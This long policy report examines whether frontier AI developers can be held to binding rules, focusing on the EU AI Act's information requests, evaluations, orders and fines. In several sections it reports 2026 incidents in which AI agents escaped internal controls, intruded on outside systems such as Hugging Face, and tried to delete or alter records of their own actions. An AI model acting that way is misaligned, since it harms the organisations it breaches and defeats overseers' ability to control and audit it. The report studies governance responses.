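# Whether binding rules on frontier AI developers can be enforced through market access, fines and diplomacy

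## What would it mean to enforce binding rules on a frontier AI developer?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can write, program and carry out long tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. Enforcing a binding rule on such a company means making it meet a legal duty even when it would rather not. Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States, where Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. The European Union adopted such a law, the AI Act, in 2024, and its executive, the European Commission, has had the power to fine developers under it since August 2026. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether pressure from abroad can change a developer's behavior.

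### The developers and the governments that can reach them

Six companies that make up nearly the whole American field signed safety promises at the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, while the other five compete to train the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic have their head offices in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs a short drive south. Outside the United States, DeepSeek and Alibaba train large models in China, and Mistral does so in France.

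Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, provides a good example. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and those whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are "large" ones with extra duties. The computing threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do, so a company that reached the same capability with much less computation could fall outside the definition.

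Governments can enforce rules on a developer through its offices, data centres, customers or revenue. Only the authorities where the offices and data centres are located can send inspectors or enforce court orders there. For OpenAI's head office, those authorities are American. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in a state court in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 over cyberattacks by its AI systems. He asked the court to order the company to test and develop its models safely, according to The Standard's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. A court in Paris or Tokyo could hardly supervise a Californian laboratory in that way. China has the same physical access to its own developers, and its Cyberspace Administration oversees several sets of AI rules, as Chee notes in *What are the emerging regulations to rein in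 AI harms?* (2026).

A developer's customers live in many countries, so many more governments can claim authority over it. New York's law covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in the state, regardless of where the company is headquartered. The EU's AI Act applies a similar principle across 27 countries. Customers also bring in revenue, but a government acting alone can collect a fine only from money and assets that the company keeps within its borders. To collect from those held elsewhere, it needs help from other governments.

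### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers began to disclose that their AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions with little human supervision, had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. The best-known case is the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share open-source AI software. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had got past internal controls and reached the open internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the breach, as did METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that had investigated it together. The investigators estimated that about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI accepted the figure, according to the Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack*. According to both reports, models had tried to delete or alter records of their own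 actions.

OpenAI was not the only developer to have such incidents. In July Anthropic revealed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*. A fourth case followed in September, which Muncaster (2026) covered in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*. An AFP survey, published in French by Blick as *Face aux risques de l'IA, les grandes puissances se divisent*, adds Google and Meta and reports that the four companies' systems intruded on several dozen websites.

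The reported figures vary by source and by what they measure. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California's complaint alleges that the company admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing, a higher number than it had made public. A company spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

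OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. The second pause came in late September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing unexpected behaviour by its agents on US government websites. The company said in a statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It later gave a different trigger for the pause, a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. Training restarted on 1 October, within a week of OpenAI announcing the pause, and the company disclosed the restart on 23 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

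So a leading developer can stop when it sees reason to, at least briefly. But OpenAI decided when to stop, set the test for resuming and judged whether it had passed. Enforcement would mean that someone other than the developer could make those decisions.

### Binding rules and voluntary commitments

A rule is binding when a court or public authority can hold a company to it without the company's agreement and impose a consequence for a breach. The AI Act is an example, since the Commission can fine the makers of large models up to 3% of their worldwide annual sales. A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can withdraw. The White House Accord, which the six companies signed in September, is voluntary. The signatories promised independent audits and oversight by their boards, but the text carries no penalties, although President Trump called it "morally binding", according to eNCA's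 *US, China, EU* (2026). At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories accepted target dates, including the end of 2026 for hiring an outside auditor. Some of the wording is noncommittal in the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). For instance, the companies "will aim to" have a board committee that reviews compliance meet by the end of January.

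The same requirement can be voluntary or binding. Alongside the AI Act, the Commission runs a voluntary scheme called the AI Pact, which invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page explains. A company can decline the invitation without penalty, but it risks a fine if it fails to meet the same obligations once they apply to it by law.

Promises do have the advantage of speed. The six companies signed within days of OpenAI's second pause, whereas two years passed between the adoption of the AI Act and the Commission's power to fine model developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step towards a standard of self-regulation, but grants that it leaves other questions of governance open. A promise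 can also acquire some legal weight once a company has made it to the public. California accuses OpenAI, under ordinary consumer protection law, of misleading consumers about its efforts to test models safely. The court has not yet ruled, but if it agrees, a developer that advertises its safety practices and then neglects them could be liable in that state even where no AI statute applies.

### Four conditions for enforcement

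Enforcing binding rules on a frontier AI developer requires jurisdiction over the company or something it values, a way to detect breaches, a sanction that outweighs what the developer gains from a breach, and the political will to impose that sanction.

Jurisdiction is the legal authority to give the company orders, or at least to set terms for something it wants. A foreign government usually has only the weaker form, which lasts as long as the developer wants to sell there. That form is poorly suited to the events of 2026. The Hugging Face breach came out of a security test, and the model that Heath describes as escaping its confinement had not been released. A government whose authority begins with a sale has less control over what happens in a laboratory months earlier, unless it makes conduct in the laboratory a condition of the sale. New York has moved in this direction by requiring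 large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

Detection looks like the hardest condition to meet from a distance, because even the developers have struggled with it. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site as early as 13 May, two months before the main breach. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what the company reported in August. In other cases the company acknowledged incidents only after outsiders had published them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. A regulator that relies on a developer's reports will miss whatever the developer missed or chose to leave out. Outside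 inspection helps but has limits. During a pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

The size of a sanction means little without the odds that it will ever arrive. Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *S* what the sanction would cost it, *d* the chance that the authority detects the breach, and *w* the chance that the authority then goes through with the sanction. A company that cares only about money will comply when

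*d* × *w* × *S* > *G*.

If each chance is one in two, the sanction has to exceed four times the gain. If either chance is zero, no sanction is large enough. The gain can be very large, because a few months' lead over competitors may be worth more than any single product. Anthropic was preparing in November to list its shares at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). A valuation that high rests mostly on expected future business, which a rule that delays the next model would directly affect.

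The inequality is a simplification. Companies also obey laws out of habit, or because their staff and customers expect it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone at OpenAI decided to have Hugging Face attacked. To prevent carelessness, a sanction has to give the company a reason to spend more on monitoring and containment before anything goes wrong.

A government can have the legal power to enforce rules on a developer but lack the political will to use it. The US federal government has legal power over every part of an American developer, yet Congress has not passed an AI law. Tam's *United States* lists several bipartisan bills that would require audits, incident reports and even ways to shut down a dangerous system, but none has been enacted. The states have been more willing to act. California has sued, and a coalition of 15 states has demanded an account of the breach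 from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The EU's political will is harder to judge. It has a law, but it has postponed the parts on high-risk uses of AI after complaints from European companies. In September, a month after the Commission gained its power to fine, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main laboratories to discuss how to support their own efforts to "pace the frontier". The invitation may be ordinary courtesy before enforcement begins, or it may reflect a preference for persuasion.

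### Three levers

A lever here is a way for governments to press a developer to comply when complying is against its interests. Governments that do not host the developer have three levers.

Market access is legal permission to offer a model or product to customers in a territory. It gives governments jurisdiction over foreign developers. The EU, for example, can set conditions for a company that has no laboratory in Europe but wants European customers. A government can also threaten to withdraw access as a sanction. Withdrawal would end the developer's revenue from those customers, but it would also take the model away from businesses and public bodies that have built their work around it. A government that expects them to complain may hesitate to carry out the threat.

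Fines are a sanction that an authority can adjust to the offence. A maximum fine tied to turnover keeps pace with a fast-growing company, unlike a fixed one. But an authority can fine only companies under its jurisdiction, and a company can pay and carry on as before unless the authority also orders it to change its conduct.

Agreements between governments, including those made through the United Nations, mainly supply political will. A government worries less about handing an advantage to a rival's companies if the rival accepts the same limits. Agreements can also extend jurisdiction, since each party can act at home against companies that the others cannot reach. Their effect depends largely on what the parties promise. On 16 November 2026 the United States, the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect the sensitive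 technologies, supply chains and infrastructure behind AI. The National, an Emirati newspaper, welcomed it but said the signatories still had to turn such commitments into "coherent rules and meaningful oversight".

Who signs also matters. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. These are promises by companies and don't oblige any government to enforce anything.

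Market access, fines and diplomacy do not by themselves detect violations. A government can make inspection a condition of market access, fine a company for withholding documents, or negotiate verification, which lets one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it. Each of these requires a law or treaty that grants the power to investigate, and staff who know what to look for.

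## What can the European Commission legally order a developer to do?

The AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) gives the European Commission its powers over AI developers. The Commission can demand documents from a developer, examine its models, require it to reduce a risk, order it to take a model off the EU market, and fine it. No article of the Act expressly lets the Commission halt a training run or close a laboratory. Its authority over models that a developer is still testing or keeps for its own use is open to dispute.

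### Which models and developers the Act covers

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Because generality is hard to measure, the European Commission uses training computation as a rough guide. Its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page sets the threshold at 10²³ arithmetic operations, which OpenAI's GPT-3 passed in 2020.

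Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as a risk specific to the capabilities of such models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that use them. The harm may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission is reviewing this threshold, which is a tenth of the figure in New York's RAISE Act.

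A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the provider can argue at the same time that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. A company therefore can't escape the extra duties just by training more efficiently, though it might under New York's definition.

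The Act applies to providers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, quotes the definition of a provider as a body that develops or commissions a model and places it on the market "whether for payment or free of charge". If a developer builds its own model into a chatbot and offers only the chatbot in the EU, the law generally still treats the model as being on the market, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

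Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the Commission a contact in the EU and possibly an early warning of violations. It adds little financial pressure, since fines under the Act's rules for general-purpose models fall on the developer.

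### The duties and the Code of Practice

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also supply information to companies that build the model into their own systems (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*), have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Act exempts open-source providers from some of this paperwork, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk (Steptoe, *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models*, 2024).

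For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds duties that deal more directly with safety. The provider must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development, release and use (RGPD, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). Finally, it must report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

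These duties mostly concern how a developer works. The Act does not limit how capable a model may be, and a developer needs no approval from the Commission before release. Article 55 requires a provider to mitigate systemic risk but does not define how much risk may remain.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, makes some of these duties more specific. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies to those whose models have systemic risk. For example, Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", and the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare,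 lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta was the most prominent developer that had not signed.

Signing the Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, describes such codes as having limited legal effect and granting no presumption of conformity. A signatory can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but the Commission may still find it in breach of Article 55. A company that breaks a promise in the Code has not necessarily broken the Act.

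Under *Article 55*, however, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Christoph adds that developers that don't sign a code can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take into account any commitments the developer made in a code.

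### Requests, evaluations and orders

Enforcement normally begins with a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may ask for the documents that providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer is still responsible for what they send. The Commission can also make a request when prompted by the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

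If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It can also go straight to an evaluation when investigating systemic risk, for example after an alert from the scientific panel. Either way, it must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. *Article 92* allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts and to request access to the model through APIs, the interfaces other programs use to reach it, or through further technical means, including source code.

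The European Commission's procedural rules of 20 July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow that access to extend to the model's weights, the numerical values it acquires in training, and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may ask to inspect and modify the system's state while they interact with it, and to have every level of access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. Such access could let evaluators test the model without any filters the developer has added to the finished product.

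The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out what the Commission can require once it has found a problem. The article refers to requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply, so they work as orders. It can require a provider to:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level
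- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The provision that lets the Commission order compliance does not mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties. To make a developer improve its safety work, the Commission would apparently have to evaluate the model first and then order the developer to reduce the risk. It could also fine the developer for breaching Article 55, because it can fine breaches of any relevant provision of the Act. The omission may be a drafting mistake, but a developer's lawyers would probably raise it.

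The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the only listed precondition is that the order be "necessary and appropriate". A developer that runs the model on its own servers would comply by cutting off customers in the EU, and customers elsewhere could keep using the model. A developer that has published the weights can stop distributing them but can't retrieve copies others have downloaded.

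Before the Commission requests information or access, or issues an order, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue, a formal discussion in which the provider can explain its internal tests and safeguards. In a dialogue about possible orders, the provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct. Such commitments could be the quickest way to get a specific safety measure adopted, since neither side has to wait for a finding of infringement. If the provider breaks them, the Commission can reopen the closed proceedings under its procedural rules.

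The same rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The power to order interim measures looks easier to attack in court than the others. It comes from rules the Commission wrote itself, under provisions of the Act that let it settle the detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines. Article 93 doesn't provide for interim measures, and the list of grounds for a fine doesn't include disobeying one. A developer could argue that the Commission has given itself a power that the legislators did not grant.

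### Fines and the developer's defences

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. The Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented should not lead to a fine.

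The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same 3% cap to infringements of the Act, failures to answer a request for information, and refusals of access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum for the last two, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which the text of the Act does not support. Christoph may have taken those figures from Article 99, where they apply to a separate offence, supplying incorrect or misleading information to authorities.

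A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million for withholding documents, rather than €200 million. If the lower cap applied, a developer with a serious breach to hide might pay less by refusing to answer than by revealing the breach, whereas a single cap sets the same maximum fine for both.

The European Commission probably cannot impose periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a company obeys, on the provider of a general-purpose model. EU law often adds such payments to fines, but the sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to punish refers only to fines. The Commission's text of the article does mention a "periodic penalty payment" in the sentence on how to set the amount, and the procedural rules mention such payments in connection with time limits. The Commission could punish continued defiance with another fine, because ignoring an order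 under Article 93 is a separate ground for one, but it would have to hear the provider again first.

Before imposing any fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission's rules give the developer at least 21 days to reply in writing, in up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The developer receives the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can generally see unredacted documents if they agree to keep them confidential, but they cannot see the Commission's internal papers.

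The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct was continuous, from the day it ended. Each request for information or other investigative step restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years. The period stops running while a case is before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine, but it can annul other decisions, such as an order to withdraw a model, only on legal grounds. Bringing a case does not automatically suspend the decision, so a developer that wants to keep its model on sale during the case has to ask the Court for a suspension.

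### The transition period and the Digital Omnibus

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Providers of models already on the EU market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Because frontier developers replace their leading models often, this exception mainly covers older models that businesses still use.

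The Digital Omnibus took effect days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but it did not change the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the computing threshold, the powers in Articles 91 to 93, the fine cap or the transition period for older models. Its best-known change postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

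The Omnibus removed the Commission's option to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its assessment.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems that run on the provider's own model. An AI system here means the finished product, such as a chatbot or an agent. ChatGPT is one example, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model behind it. These powers are in some respects tougher than those over the models.

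| | General-purpose model | AI system that runs on the provider's own model |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The Commission can fine a provider that does not answer | A simple request is voluntary, but a formal decision compels an answer |
| Entry to business premises | No express power | Officials can enter premises in the EU, copy records and question staff |
| Broken commitments | The Commission can reopen proceedings | The AI Office can fine the company as well as reopen proceedings |
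| Periodic penalty payments | No express power | Up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day |

For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day on average, the daily penalty could reach €5 million. But the AI Office can use these powers only to enforce obligations that relate to AI systems, such as the ban on generating intimate images. These powers don't appear to cover a developer's duty under Article 55 to assess the risks of a model. The power of entry also applies only within the EU, so the Office can't use it to enter laboratories in California.

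### Models under test or in internal use

Several of the incidents of 2026 happened during testing, and at least one of the models involved had not been released. The Act's wording gives developers a strong argument that the Commission has no power over unreleased models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a model is placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On this reading, an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the duties in Articles 53 and 55 don't apply to it.

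In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission takes the broader view that a model's life begins with the main training run, and it expects providers to manage systemic risk from then on. Parts of the Act support this. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can be before training ends. The view also has a practical basis, since a developer that began assessing risks only on the day of release would be too late to prevent some of them.

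The two positions are easier to reconcile once the developer releases the model in the EU, because the duties then clearly apply. The documentation must cover how the company trained and tested the model. A developer that had done no safety testing would be in breach from the day of release. The Act can therefore influence development before release by making safety testing a condition of later sale. It remains unclear whether the Commission could act before the release, or punish a lapse in testing that occurred when the exclusion arguably still applied.

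According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model can count as placed on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that checks every answer from a chatbot sold in Europe would probably qualify.

Recital 97 of the Act contains an exception for models in purely internal use. According to the European Commission's 2024 guidance, the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, so the Act would apply even to a frontier model that never leaves the company. But this argument relies on a recital, which explains a law without being binding, and the EU's courts do not let a recital override an article. The model also needs some connection with the EU. A developer's European staff might create one by using the model at work, but it is hard to see how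 a research model that runs only in California has reached the European market.

OpenAI could argue that the July breach of Hugging Face took place during a test and that the exclusion covers it. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, which poorly describes an agent breaking out of a controlled test.

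The Commission would have a better case if any of the agents ran on a model already available in the EU. Its case might also be better if any ran on an unreleased model from the same main training run as a released one, because its guidelines treat later versions from one run as the same model. Even without such a link, the Commission could ask OpenAI whether the breach revealed weaknesses in how it protects the other models it provides in the EU, and fine it for a false answer.

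The dispute also affects the emergency power to keep a model off the market. The Commission can use this power before a model's first release only if there is a prima facie infringement, and there can't be one if the developer's duties begin only with the release. If the EU's courts adopted the narrow reading, the Commission would usually have to wait until a dangerous model was on the market in Europe before ordering the developer to withdraw it.

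## Can the Commission find out whether a developer is breaking the rules?

The Commission can demand a developer's records and test its models, but in the first four months of enforcement it depended mostly on what developers told it. It learned of some incidents from the press. Some breaches of the copyright rules are easy to spot, because anyone can check whether a developer has published the required summary of its training data, but evidence of poor safety testing mostly stays inside the company.

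### Where the AI Office gets its information

The most detailed source is the developer's own documentation of how it trained and tested a model. But the developer chooses many of the tests and writes up the results, so the documentation can be accurate and still omit a danger that nobody looked for. The Commission can fine a developer for giving false information, but it first has to learn from another source that the information is false.

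Developers must also report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk, unprompted. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew of them, officials said on 31 July, according to Foo (2026). But a developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, and it might argue that the duty doesn't cover a model under test. That made it unclear whether the duty covered the Hugging Face breach, according to a New York Times article that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

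Outside evaluators can find problems that the developer's staff missed. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner in charge of technology policy, says the Act obliges providers of very capable models to have external experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. Article 55 requires adversarial testing but doesn't say who must do it, so a developer could argue that testing by its own employees is enough. Outside evaluators also usually depend on the developer for access and time. Virkkunen told journalists in October that the models had become so advanced that evaluating them was increasingly difficult and required great expertise and enough time, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

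The Scientific Panel, whose alerts can lead directly to an evaluation, has 60 members serving two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Its members don't work inside the laboratories, so they are more likely to notice a danger in a released model or a published paper than a lapse in internal testing. The panel is new and first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. None of the published accounts mentions an alert so far.

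Businesses that build a developer's model into their own products have the right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89(2) of the Act. A well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds to open an inquiry, according to Mondaq. These businesses can notice missing documentation or strange behaviour, but they can't see how the developer trained the model. Some will hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

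Employees know much more, and when enforcement began, the Commission launched an online tool through which people working in technology can report illegal conduct confidentially, and another for users, according to McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). But many of the people who train frontier models work in California, where EU rules against retaliation would probably be hard to enforce. In November the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, called for stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information, in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The draft rules covered AI systems, but an employee with evidence about a model would face similar risks.

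McNeil reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a developer's employees during investigations. Mondaq, however, describes interviews as part of inspections of AI systems, so it is less clear that officials could compel the people who trained the model to talk.

Several sources help less than they would if they were independent, because many of them rely on the developer noticing a problem. Suppose documents, incident reports and whistleblowers each have a one-in-five chance of exposing a breach. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Now suppose none of them can expose a breach unless someone at the company notices it first, which happens half the time. The chance falls to about 24%, and adding more sources of the same kind can't raise it above 50%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the Commission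 needs some sources that don't depend on the developer, such as victims, outside researchers and its own tests.

### The requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had already received requests. The later date may come from a LinkedIn message that Virkkunen posted on the weekend of 29 August, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

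The Office titled the document a "Simple request for information", but the companies had to answer or risk a fine.

The Office sent the safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models. It asked how they protected their models, used external experts to test them and monitored them after release. It also sent guidance on conducting external evaluations. This could make the next round of evaluations easier to compare, and it makes it harder for a developer to claim that it didn't know what the Office expected.

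The other requests were about copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, they went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the Office about compliance. The Office could identify these companies without visiting a lab or waiting for a complaint. Mondaq says more than 30 companies received these requests. Virkkunen said about 20, which fits better with the Commission's statement that just over 30 companies had received requests of either kind.

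The Commission at first declined to name the recipients. On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) reports that she was assessing the responses by then. A month later she said that the companies had answered the first safety questions and that the AI Office was still analysing the answers. Neither side appears to have published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies gave evidence of their safety work or mainly described their policies.

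On 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which Virkkunen disclosed a few days later. The Office asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe and which models were involved. A Commission spokesperson added that it also wanted to know how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

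Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. She said that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, that the Commission had sometimes learned of cases from the press, and that other developers had also had incidents. Her account fits what officials said in July, since the early warnings concerned the first incidents and several others became known later.

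The November questions suggest that the Commission could establish little from incident reports alone. Three months after gaining its powers, it was still asking for a basic count. With a full answer, it could compare the companies' reports with what victims and researchers had found.

On 1 December Virkkunen took a firmer line after a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers. She said providers could not continue to develop, sell or use a model if it posed an unacceptable systemic risk, and that the Commission would make full use of its enforcement powers, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). This goes further than Article 55, which sets no limit on the remaining risk. In practice the developer judges first whether a risk is acceptable, and the Commission would need its own evidence to overrule that judgment.

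No account published up to 4 December reports that the Commission had evaluated a model under its new powers, issued an order or imposed a fine. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Ursula von der Leyen's party, had already complained in the autumn that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Virkkunen answered in Lisbon that the first step is always a request for information and that investigations could follow. That describes the procedure fairly, and four months is not long for a first case. But customers may have moved to a newer model by the time a slow investigation ends.

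### Staff and access to models

The unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 people at the end of July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a written reply to a member of the European Parliament, saying that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

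If 40 people were split equally among the ten or so companies that received the safety questions, each company would get about four. Those four would have to read the company's documents, follow up its incident reports and prepare any evaluation, while the company could assign whole teams and outside lawyers to the case. The Office can concentrate on one or two developers, as it did in November, but then it has less time for the others.

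McNeil reports that the Commission was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* puts the combined staff of the safety unit and the unit responsible for regulation and compliance at 71, with about 40 more positions expected during 2027. The 38 and the 40 may be largely the same posts, in which case many of the new staff will arrive only in the second year of enforcement.

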